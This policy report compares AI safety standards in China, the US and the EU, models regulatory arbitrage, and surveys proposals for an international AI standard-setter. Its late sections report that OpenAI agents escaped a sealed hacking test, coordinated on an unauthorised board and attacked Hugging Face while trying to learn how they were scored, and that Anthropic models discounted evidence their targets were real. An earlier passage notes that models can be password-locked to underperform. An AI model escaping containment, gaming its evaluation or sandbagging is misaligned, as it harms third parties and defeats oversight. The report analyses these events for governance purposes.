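In China, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, writes most of the standards on AI safety. It works closely with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and is therefore much closer to the government than JTC 21 is to the European Commission. A second committee, under the industry ministry, deals with standards for the AI industry more broadly.

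TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework sets out China's general approach. The first version appeared in September 2024 and version 2.0 a year later. Version 2.0 covers flaws in the technology itself, harm from particular uses, and wider effects on society. The risks it lists include AI helping with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and people losing control of an AI system. It proposes grading a system's risk by where people use it, how capable it is and how widely it is used. The framework is guidance and contains no test that Heron could pass or fail.

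Since August 2023, companies have had to undergo a security assessment and register with the regulator before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. In practice, this includes most chatbots. The national standard GB/T 45654, in force since November 2025, describes what such a service should achieve. It largely carries over an unusually specific technical document that TC260 issued in February 2024.

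That document listed 31 risks. The first group concerned "core socialist values" and included inciting people to overthrow the state. The others were discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of individuals' rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medicine. The company had to test its model in three ways, doing the work itself or paying someone else to do it:

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
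|---|---|---|
| Is the content acceptable? | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Does the model refuse what it should? | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Does it answer what it should? | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The third test kept companies from passing the second with a model that refused every question. It included questions on Chinese politics and culture, so a model could not pass by avoiding those subjects.

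A company was not to use a source of training data if more than 5 per cent of a sample from it was illegal or harmful. People also had to check at least 4,000 items of the data by hand and judge at least 96 per cent of them acceptable. American testing agreements focus instead on what the finished model can do.

These are the numerical pass marks that ISO/IEC committees and European drafters have mostly avoided. China could set them because one government decided how much risk to accept, without having to agree on it with anyone else. Pass marks make results easy to interpret, but an average can hide a serious failure. The question bank had to include only 20 questions on some risks. If a company drew 1,000 questions at random from a bank of 2,000, about ten would cover any one of those risks, and a model that failed all ten would lose only one percentage point.

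The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, which companies are not required to follow. But a company that wants approval has good reason to follow it, since the regulator needs some basis for judging the assessment. The effect is similar to the EU's presumption of conformity, although no Chinese law guarantees that following the standard is enough for approval. Other standards are mandatory, including one from 2025 on labelling AI-generated content.

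The review has a large gap because it covers only services for the public in China, not models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad. China may soon widen its approach. On 3 November 2026 the country's economic planning agency announced faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Such standards could in principle apply to training and internal use, which the present review does not cover.

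### How the two systems compare

| | CAISI testing | White House Accord | China's generative AI review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | The same, and models that break into other systems | Forbidden content, discrimination, violations of rights |
| Who tests | A government centre | The company, then an auditor it hires | The company or its contractor; the regulator reviews the result |
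| Pass mark | None published | Each company's own | Fixed percentages |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary | Review required by law; standard formally recommended |

Suppose Heron's developer has results from all three. An American official would learn almost nothing about viruses or ransomware from the Chinese result, and a Chinese official would learn almost nothing from CAISI's about whether Heron gives acceptable answers on Chinese politics. Mutual recognition makes sense when two tests are meant to provide the same assurance by different methods. These tests are meant to provide different assurances, so a crosswalk between them would have many empty cells.

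The US and Chinese governments overlap more in their concerns than in what they test. TC260's framework and CAISI's mandate both include weapons, and the framework's concern about loss of control has a counterpart in the accord's monitoring of alignment. Most governments want to prevent people from using chatbots to build biological weapons, whatever their views on free speech. A joint method for testing that risk would not require either country to adopt the other's view of acceptable content. The difficulty is secrecy, because neither side would readily share its most dangerous test questions with the other.

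China is not a member of the Network, so for now American and Chinese experts write AI standards together mainly in SC 42. The committee's tests have so far dealt little with such dangers.

### Talks on serious incidents

In autumn 2026 the American and Chinese governments held talks on notifying each other of serious AI incidents. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had listed dialogue with China as a priority for the Super Intelligence Force that Daws describes.

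Incident notification would require much less agreement than common tests. The two countries would need to define a serious incident, set a deadline for reporting it and name someone to receive the report. They could do this even if they disagreed about how to evaluate Heron before release. Notification would be useful because, in the past year, models under test have got into outsiders' computer systems. If an American AI agent entered a Chinese hospital's network, a prompt warning would help the hospital contain it and make Beijing less likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

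Even agreeing on what counts as an incident would take work, as the difference between New York and the EU over stolen model weights suggests. A government might also hesitate to report an incident that revealed how capable its companies' unreleased models were, or that its security had failed. Because the other government could not easily tell that an incident had gone unreported, there would be an incentive to stay silent, especially in the most embarrassing cases.

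Nuclear safety offers an encouraging precedent. Within months of the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments agreed on a convention that requires a country to give notice of a nuclear accident whose radiation could cross its borders. But other countries can detect radiation themselves, as Sweden did before the Soviet Union had announced anything, while an AI incident may leave no trace that they can attribute. Military hotlines are a less encouraging precedent. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China declined the American defence secretary's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart.

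## Regulatory arbitrage by AI developers

Developers hold products back from Europe because of its rules, but most of the documented cases concern data protection. There is no proven case of a developer changing a product or restructuring its business to escape an AI safety rule. That may change, since the EU has been able to enforce its rules on frontier models only since August 2026, whereas banks had ten years to build up the securitisations that weakened the first Basel accord.

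### A developer's choice

Suppose the EU has stricter rules than Heron's other markets, and the developer decides product by product how to respond. Four yearly amounts matter:

- R, what the product earns in the EU before the cost of complying
- C, the cost of complying there
- V, the cost of running a second version for the rest of the world
- S, what the developer saves elsewhere by following laxer rules

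A developer that stays in the EU pays C. It must also either pay V for a second version or give up S by selling the strict version everywhere, and it will choose whichever costs less. Staying is therefore worth

R − C − min(V, S)

If this is negative, the developer leaves. Otherwise, it applies the strict rule everywhere if V is greater than S, and splits the product if V is less than S.

| Product (€ million a year) | R | C | V | S | Best choice |
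|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron, the model | 100 | 20 | 30 | 10 | One strict version everywhere |
| Heron's voice assistant | 40 | 10 | 5 | 25 | Two versions |
| Heron's image tool | 8 | 12 | 2 | 6 | Leave the EU |

One strict version of the model is worth 70, while two versions are worth 50. For the voice assistant, one version is worth 5 and two are worth 25.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules through choices like the one in the first row. Canadians get the European version of Heron even if Canada doesn't copy the European rule, because a separate version for them isn't worth making.

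The effect depends on a large European market and a product that is expensive to split into regional versions, and software is often easy to split. Rules about training data may well spread beyond Europe, as in the case of Heron Hire. But a developer can easily switch off a feature in individual countries, and a confidential report to the AI Office changes nothing for a customer in Toronto.

There is little direct evidence of the Brussels effect in AI. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) searched Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, and found more than 1,500 public records that mention the Act. That is few for a site with millions of repositories, and a developer can mention the Act without changing a model to comply with it. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) treats the Act as an immediate concern for African banks and technology companies, partly because it applies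 to a bank in Nairobi if people in the EU use the output of the bank's AI system. If the bank also followed the Act for its Kenyan customers, that would be the Brussels effect.

### Products withheld from Europe

The most systematic evidence is GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of releases in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK, relative to the United States. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26 per cent in the EU and 15 per cent in the UK. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases to regulation. Nine others had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

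Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies had trained on personal data. Image, audio and video features had more problems than text features. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. However, the Act's rules on general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

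GovAI relied on public sources for the reasons, and a company that wants looser rules has a motive to publicly blame the existing ones. According to CEPA, a think tank, many European policymakers believe American companies delay products to make a political point, while the companies insist they are being prudent.

In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, which handle images and sound as well as text, from the EU but not from the UK. The two have similar data protection laws, as ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* points out, so the wording of the law can't explain the difference. GovAI attributes the broader gap between the two markets to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower guidance there on how the law applies to language models. Meta may well have been reacting to that, but a company making a political point would also have chosen the EU rather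 than the UK, so the comparison doesn't rule out protest.

Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus is a clearer case of a developer being cautious about one part of a product. Its web app reached the EU 71 days late, although it was the highest-ranked model at the time, but European programmers could build on the model as soon as Americans could. A legal worry about the model itself would have delayed both the app and programmers' access. Waiting can also be cheap. A 71-day delay would cost the voice assistant in the table about €8 million in European earnings, and the developer would gain overall if clearer guidance then saved it more than that.

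Ordinary commercial delays should look different from delays caused by regulation. If Heron's developer were short of chips, customers in Brazil and Japan would wait too. If a rule were the reason, only the features that trigger it would be late, and the developer would release them soon after a regulator settled the disputed point. An internal memo comparing the cost of complying with the cost of waiting would be better evidence than either pattern, but outsiders rarely see one except in a court case.

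Some well-known delays are ambiguous by these tests. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports that Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, reached the EU nine months after the United States and at first appeared in only eight member states. EU law applies in all 27 member states, so it cannot alone explain why the other 19 waited longer. Language or national law may also have played a role.

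Regulation can also delay a release without any arbitrage by the developer. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) recounts that Baidu held back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months while Chinese regulators completed a mandatory security assessment. Baidu was following the strict rule, and it could hardly abandon its home market. Small European companies are in a similar position. In a survey reported in Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, a third of developers at such companies had removed or downgraded features to comply with regulation.

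Companies also use the prospect of arbitrage to argue against having rules at all. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes OpenAI's warning that regulation will drive AI development to countries with minimal oversight. The choice model gives a rough check on such warnings. A company that moves its office must still comply when it sells in Europe, and giving up European customers is profitable only if the rules cost more than those customers bring in, which seems unlikely for most frontier models.

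The delays have become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, GovAI found no publicly released model that a company had delayed or withheld in either market. It did find that US export controls had led Anthropic to pull two models, Fable and Mythos, and it suggests that American security policy may now be the larger obstacle for Europeans. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) quotes John Lidiard, a GovAI researcher, who wants policymakers to consider lost access when they design AI rules.

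### Refusing the EU Code

Meta declined to sign the EU's Code of Practice in 2025, although signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. The major Chinese developers are also missing from the European Commission's list of signatories.

The European Commission still expects Meta to show that it complies with the law, so the company has given up a ready-made method of doing so and must design and defend its own. This would be a form of avoidance if Meta's method required less of the company and the Commission accepted it anyway.

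Refusing to sign the Code carried little risk in the first year, because the Commission could not yet fine anyone under these rules. It now can, and *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can also restrict access to a model. The Commission could find out why Meta refused by asking for its test records. The refusal would look like a protest or a dislike of the Code's wording if the records were as thorough as a signatory's, whereas much thinner records would suggest that Meta had found a way to spend less on compliance.

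xAI signed only the safety chapter, which is for the most advanced models. The chapters it left out, on transparency and copyright, apply to every provider of general-purpose models, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). If xAI had mainly wanted to avoid safety testing, it chose the wrong chapter.

### Avoidance within the AI Act

The AI Act leaves many ways to obey its letter while defeating its purpose. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) calls this "avoision" and sorts it into three tiers.

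| Tier | The company's aim | Possible move under the Act | Precedent from another field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Escape the Act altogether | Put a person or ordinary software between the AI and its European users | Seed producers altered crops with radiation once the EU regulated genetic modification |
| Exemptions | Qualify for an exception | Present commercial work as scientific research, or publish a model in a form few can use | Japan killed about 330 whales a year for "research" |
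| Categories | Fall under lighter duties | Keep training below the compute threshold, or market a teaching tool as a general-purpose model | Chrysler designed a small car to count as a light truck |

The cost of compliance gives AI developers a plausible motive for regulatory arbitrage. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the EU AI Act could cost up to €400,000 or add as much as 17 per cent to the cost of developing a system. But they acknowledge that little such conduct has been documented under the Act so far, so they draw their precedents from farming, whaling and cars.

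Some of the moves would also fail under the law as written. Yew and colleagues suggest that deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, might put their servers outside the EU. Wherever the servers are, Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers any deployer established or located in the EU, as well as providers and deployers elsewhere if the system's output is used in the EU. If an employer in Munich runs Heron Hire on servers in Singapore, the Act applies because the employer is in the EU. If it instead pays a company in Singapore to run the tool and send back the rankings, the Act still applies because the output is used in Munich. Google made a similar argument about remote servers in a biometric privacy case in Illinois, and the court refused to dismiss the case because the photographs came from Illinois residents.

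The company has a stronger case if a person outside the EU makes the final choice. If a recruiter in Singapore reads Heron Hire's ranking and then emails her own choice to Munich, the company could argue that only her decision reached the EU. An introductory passage of the Act extends it to output "intended to be used" in the EU, specifically to prevent circumvention, but courts have yet to interpret this. An inspector could compare her choices with the tool's and, if they match 99 times out of 100, conclude that she adds very little.

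The number of operations used to train a model is roughly six times its number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens therefore uses about 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the 10²⁵ threshold at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. Another trillion tokens would exceed that. A developer could stop at 8 trillion tokens and lose hardly any capability. It could also use a large model to train a smaller one that performs almost as well, a technique called distillation. The Act's introduction counts the computation spent on generating synthetic training data towards the total, which limits this option, but it does not mention the training of the large model. The European Commission's guidelines also set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations, which a model's training must exceed for the Commission to treat it as general-purpose.

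The closest documented case of a company designing a product to fit under an AI threshold is Nvidia's A800 chip. After the United States restricted exports of the A100 chip to China in 2022, Nvidia sold the A800 there, a version with a slower connection between chips that put it below the limit. No one has shown that a model developer did the same. If several did, models would cluster just under the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, with few just above it. This pattern would be hard to detect because developers often keep their exact figures secret. Frontier developers are also unlikely to limit their models this way. Heron used 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and the capability lost by cutting that by 95 per cent would probably matter far more to its developer than the paperwork saved.

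The Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities. This gives developers a reason to make their models look less capable, and Yew and colleagues expect some to choose benchmarks on which their models do poorly. Researchers have shown that a developer could also train a model to do badly unless the user supplies a password. Outside testers who work hard to elicit a model's full capabilities would detect selective benchmarking more easily than a password lock.

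### Models that stay in-house

OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in March 2023. The AI Act became law more than a year after the release, so OpenAI was not avoiding it. But a developer that kept its most capable model internal for a similar period today could use it for months before owing the AI Office a report.

It is an open question whether the EU AI Act covers internal use, according to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025). One argument for coverage is that the Act applies to a provider that supplies an AI system "for own use in the Union". However, the Act exempts development work before release and systems that serve only scientific research. Pistillo concludes that internal use arguably triggers the Act unless the system was built and used solely for scientific research. The law firm Weil tells its clients that the Act generally does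 not cover a general-purpose model used only internally if the model is not essential to a product or service and does not affect people's rights.

The location of internal use might help a developer, unlike the location of its servers. If Heron's engineers use an unreleased version in Toronto to help write the next model, the developer can argue that this is not use in the Union. California's SB 53 avoids much of this ambiguity by explicitly mentioning internal use.

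The gap matters even if no company exploits it on purpose. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI found that the model with the broadest confirmed role was a research model it had never released. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, uses the case to argue that companies cannot assume such models are outside the Act. It would be reasonable to suspect arbitrage if, once the EU began enforcing its rules, developers kept models in-house for longer without a matching increase in safety work. California's confidential reports on internal use might reveal this, but the EU has no automatic right to see them.

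### Weights that anyone can download

In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said that its customer-service agent relied heavily on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba publishes the weights of many Qwen models, so an American company can download and run them on its own computers without dealing with Alibaba.

Rules that depend on who developed a model, and where, work badly in this situation. China's review covers only chatbots offered to its own public. The Californian and New York laws impose duties on the company that trained a frontier model, not on companies that only download one. Even if those laws covered a Chinese developer, an American state would have trouble collecting a penalty from it.

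The EU has gone further than the American states. The law firm Freshfields explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, uploading a model to a public repository in the course of business can count as placing it on the EU market. A developer can therefore have duties in Europe without an office there. If the developer clearly excludes the EU, whoever builds the model into a product for Europeans becomes the provider instead.

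This gives developers a legal way to avoid their duties, and Weil advises American providers that want to stay outside the Act to exclude European use in their contracts. Meta's licences for its multimodal Llama models did this by denying rights to people and companies based in the EU, though they let Europeans use products that others had built on the models. A small German company that used a model despite such an exclusion could become responsible for documenting it without ever having seen its training data.

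Enforcement is the weaker part of the European approach, because deleting a model from a repository doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, warns that Chinese open models are closing the gap in capability while appearing to have weaker safeguards and to be harder for Western regulators to reach. Its evidence includes a finding by the security company Palo Alto Networks that DeepSeek's R1 was highly susceptible to jailbreaking. R1 came out in January 2025, so the finding is little evidence about current models. However strong a model's safeguards are, anyone who has the weights can retrain it to stop refusing.

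Chinese developers could have reason to publish their models simply to win customers, even if they aren't trying to avoid American or European rules. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, praised Alibaba's Qwen for being good, fast and cheap. Lawmakers could reach downloaded models by putting duties on the companies that use them. Airbnb, for example, can test its customer-service agent before customers use it, whoever trained the underlying model. But a criminal who downloads the same weights to write ransomware would ignore such duties.

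### Sandboxes and useful differences

The AI Act's national sandboxes for supervised trials could allow arbitrage inside the EU. This remains a prediction, and *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* also gives reasons to expect little arbitrage. Participation is voluntary, a sandbox cannot relax the Act's rules, and a company that completes one gets no presumption of conformity.

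A regulator running a lenient sandbox could still interpret the rules in a developer's favour. Suppose Heron Hire's developer asks whether a manager who glances at each ranking provides enough human oversight. If one country's regulator says yes, the developer can cite that answer to inspectors in the other 26. Possible signs of arbitrage would include companies applying in countries where they do no other business, or trying a second country after getting an unwelcome answer in the first.

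Common guidance from the Commission is the obvious remedy, but too much of it would defeat one purpose of sandboxes. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) describes them as a way for regulators to learn from experiments and adapt the rules. If all 27 countries had to give the same answer about human oversight from the start, nobody would find out whether a different answer worked better.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* makes a similar case for the American states, calling them "laboratories of democracy" whose attempts could guide a federal law. It finds that the most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice passed. So far the states have mostly tested which bills can pass, and it is too early to know which reduce risk.

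The EU and the UK have similar data protection laws but enforce them differently, so comparing them gave GovAI some idea of how enforcement affects access to new models. The study did not measure whether enforcement made Europeans' personal data any safer.

Regulatory experiments are easiest to defend when the people who chose the rule also bear its consequences. If Singapore adopted a lax rule for hiring tools, Singaporean job applicants would suffer most of the harm, and other countries could learn from the results. A lax rule for models that can help design a virus would put those other countries at risk too.

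## Proposals for an international AI standard-setter

A country put at risk by another's lax rules on frontier models has no international body to appeal to. ISO and IEC can publish standards and the Network can publish guidance, but none of them can make a government adopt what they publish. Several proposals would create a stronger body. They differ on who would check compliance, and most do not specify what would happen to a developer or country that failed to comply.

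### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. The organization would work with national regulators to write minimum standards for civilian AI, then assess whether each country had put them into law and could enforce them. National regulators would still supervise the companies.

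Certified countries would enforce certification by banning imports of products that contain AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. If China were uncertified, for instance, Airbnb could not offer a customer-service agent built on Alibaba's Qwen in any certified country, even if it ran the model on its own computers.

The design borrows from aviation, shipping and the rules against money laundering. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether other countries' regulators meet the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency. In 2021 it found that Mexico's regulator fell short, and Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until the country regained its rating two years later. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets the rules against money laundering, publishes lists of countries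 with weak controls, and banks elsewhere treat business with those countries as riskier. Basel's peer reviewers also grade national rules, but a bad grade does not block access to a market.

Trager and colleagues sketch three kinds of licence as an example of what the standards might contain. A developer would need one for each model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, perhaps 10²⁴ operations, and another for the company itself, which would have to show that its security was adequate. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need the third, and could not rent computing power to anyone unlicensed. Heron, at 2 × 10²⁶ operations, is 200 times the model threshold. Because the model licence applies before training, it would also cover a version of Heron that the developer never sold, which EU law may not do. The United States, China and the EU do not require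 a licence to train a frontier model, so all three would fail this version of the test at first.

International sanctions are often weak because the country that imposes them bears the cost while others share the benefit. Trager and colleagues suggest making a trade ban on uncertified countries a condition of certification. A government that kept importing from an uncertified country would lose its own certificate, so governments could avoid enforcing the rules only by acting together.

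The scheme's proponents acknowledge that if a key market left, other countries could follow. Suppose a country's companies earn 40 a year from AI exports to certified countries, with half coming from the United States, 30 per cent from the EU and the rest from elsewhere, and would save 10 a year under laxer rules. While every certified country enforces the import ban, the country would lose 40 by leaving and save only 10. If the United States left, the country would still have 20 at stake. If the EU also left, only 8 would be at stake, less than the 10 the country would save by dropping out.

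The threat of an import ban is weakest against the United States, the country that matters most. Much of the world relies on American models and chips, so countries that banned American AI would hurt themselves, perhaps more than they hurt American developers. Software is also harder to stop at a border than aircraft are, and Trager and colleagues expect that export controls would have to evolve to cover it.

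Secrecy is another difficulty. The permanent members of the UN Security Council all want to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which makes nuclear inspections easier to organise, but their interests in AI diverge. Some governments might use an inspectorate to learn how rivals' models work. Leaving inspections to each developer's home country reduces that danger, but setting standards can also expose secrets. If one developer found a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power, the organisation would need to know about it to set the right threshold, and the developer's government might refuse to disclose it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) faced a similar problem with national intelligence on secret nuclear sites, so it restricted such material to a few staff and punished leaks. Trager and colleagues think similar procedures would help with AI but would not fully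 solve the problem.

The scheme is strict, but a small country that could not afford its own inspectors could still join. Its government could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf, and would keep the power to punish them.

### Three roles for the safety institutes

A less ambitious approach is to give government testing institutes a larger role in writing standards. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* compares three groupings, which differ mainly in whether they include China.

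| Who takes part | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The EU and ten countries that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration, without China | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the others | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All members of SC 42, including China | Low | High | Low | Shared vocabulary and technical interfaces |

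The ratings date from 2024 and can now be compared with events. The Network resembles the first grouping, but it took twenty months to issue guidance and has not attempted thresholds, so the "high" rating was optimistic about speed. The rating in the second row has held up better, since the United States and China chose incidents as the subject of their talks in autumn 2026. The paper also suggested that a small group could draft standards and pass them to SC 42 for wider agreement. Singapore has done something similar by basing its proposal for ISO/IEC 42119-8 partly on the Network's joint exercises.

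The second grouping has political obstacles on both sides. American officials suspect China of trying to manipulate international organisations, and China has little reason to join a forum made up mostly of American allies. The paper therefore allows for talks between the two countries alone, although these would have less legitimacy.

None of the three groupings includes a body that can enforce standards. The institutes could agree that a score of 70 per cent on the virus questions was too high, but Heron's developer could ignore them until a legislature wrote the limit into law. Many of the institutes would also need a wider mandate and more staff even to write standards.

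### The incidents of 2026

The debate became more urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped a test of their hacking skill, broke into real computer systems and attacked Hugging Face. Such tests give a model targets inside an environment that is supposed to be sealed. The evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Their main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

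Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes the company's incidents to a configuration error that connected its models to the internet, although the company had told them they were in a simulation. The models discounted evidence that their targets were real.

These incidents weakened two assumptions behind earlier proposals. The first was that testing a dangerous model before release prevents it from doing harm, whereas in these cases the testing itself caused harm. A common standard would therefore need to cover how testers isolate and monitor a model and whom they must warn if it escapes, as well as how they score it. The second assumption was that unreleased models concern only the country where they are developed. On 23 September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government database of health statistics,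 according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

That same day, the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. In the General Assembly's annual debate, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". China, the other leading AI power, took the opposite position, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

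The G7 had already discussed a new body in June, so the incidents were not the only cause. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto describes two earlier shocks: the release of Anthropic's Mythos, which exposed weaknesses in governments' cybersecurity, and an American order, a few days before the summit, that cut off other G7 countries from the latest US models. Some governments therefore wanted an international body partly to secure access to American models, which is a different aim from making those models safe.

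### Canada's Technology Stability Board

At the G7 meeting in Evian, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a forum where countries could set AI standards together, according to OpenAI's Chris Lehane. Lehane said the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, a former central banker, compared it to the Financial Stability Board (Hemmadi, 2026, *G7 leaders and tech CEOs look for common front on AI standards*). The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind reportedly wanted the United States to lead any such effort, and Carney reportedly accepted that it could.

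By September Canada was promoting the idea as a "technology stability board". Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, raised it with G7 colleagues on 22 September, a few days after discussing AI safety with other G20 countries. According to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026), he wants the board to evaluate models before release. In his reported remarks, Solomon did not say who would belong to the board, who would pay for it, or what would happen if a model did badly.

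The Financial Stability Board, which G20 leaders created in 2009 after the banking crisis, offers some guidance for an international AI standard-setter. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, including those of the United States and China, to look for weaknesses in the financial system and monitor whether members carry out agreed reforms. Each year it lists the banks whose failure would endanger the world economy. It cannot compel its members to act. For instance, its *Further work by jurisdictional authorities and private sector necessary* (2026) warns that progress on a G20 plan for international payments depends on what national authorities do to implement it.

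Solomon's proposal to evaluate models before release would go well beyond the precedent of the Financial Stability Board, which does not examine individual banks. To evaluate Heron, his board would need testers, secure computers, dangerous test questions and access to an unreleased model. It could instead rely on national institutes and check their work, which would be cheaper and closer to how the Financial Stability Board operates, but developers and their home governments would still control most of the evidence.

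Membership matters just as much. A body modelled on the Financial Stability Board would include China, but participants at Evian talked about aligning standards "between the democracies", as Aidan Gomez of the Canadian developer Cohere put it. A board of democracies could share sensitive tests more easily but would have no say over Chinese models.

Three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to back the board, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). In their open letter, they also objected that the EU's strictest duties rest on developers' own declarations, and asked that officials be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports similar support in Ottawa, where some policy advisers privately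 doubted that the United States was acting in good faith on AI safety.

Canada has been a hesitant leader. When Solomon took office, he warned against too much regulation and said Canada would not act alone if the United States and China were not interested in governing AI, according to paNOW, a Canadian news site. On the day of the Security Council's meeting on AI, a clear opportunity to claim the lead, he spoke of working alongside partners and suggested that the government was not taking a leading role, according to *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (The Canadian Press, 2026). By 3 December he was telling reporters that something had to be set up very quickly, according to *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (Karadeglija, 2026).

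Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a rival design in July. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, describes a US-led body that would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry if necessary. FINRA is the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of a government agency. It writes rules, inspects firms and can fine or expel them, and it has power because brokers generally cannot deal with the public without joining. A similar body for AI could be just as powerful in the United States if Congress required developers to join, but foreigners would have to trust an American institution with their safety.

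### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026 the presidents and prime ministers of several countries published a joint statement, the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which Finland's president and Norway's prime minister had initiated. The signatories ask three groups to act:

- companies, to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks
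- governments and regional organisations, to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to trusted evaluation
- UN member states, to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross capability thresholds

The version of *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on the Finnish president's website carried 22 signatures that day, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The list included Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, and remained open to others. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed a day later.

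Although the text uses the word "mandatory", the signatories address that request to companies, and none commits to passing a law. The proposed institution could convene governments if Heron crossed a threshold, but somebody would first have to set the threshold, and the governments would still have to decide what to do.

President Trump rejected the whole approach the next day, telling the General Assembly that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme" to control AI. A reasonable worry behind this is that countries without frontier developers would hold most of the votes in a UN body and could impose costs on American companies that they did not bear themselves. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the countries most advanced in AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, though the other members would then worry about being outvoted on risks that also affect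 them.

Supporters of common standards often ask for less than the American government fears. Singapore signed the Call, and in Lee (2026), *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, its minister Tan Kiat How asks for agreement on what tests measure, when a result should trigger extra safeguards, and how countries report failures. He does not want every country to regulate AI in the same way, but agreeing on when to trigger extra safeguards would still require a shared threshold, or at least a shared way of choosing one.

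The UN could also start from existing texts. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance brought together 170 countries in Geneva in July. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's science minister propose a common baseline drawn from texts including the Hiroshima code, the OECD's principles, and ISO and NIST standards. They also want independent tests against agreed thresholds before release, and a few cross-border sandboxes in which regulators try out their rules together. The baseline would be quick to assemble, but it would not supply the thresholds, because the texts they list contain few numerical limits.

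In November, UN secretary-general António Guterres called for a global AI framework with independent oversight, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence*. He argued that countries exposed to the technology should have a say in decisions about it.

### The Paris Declaration

The Call was a request by governments, whereas the Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026 is a more specific, joint commitment by governments and companies. The table sets out its main terms (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

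| Subject | Commitment | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and methods | No deadline, and no body to write them |
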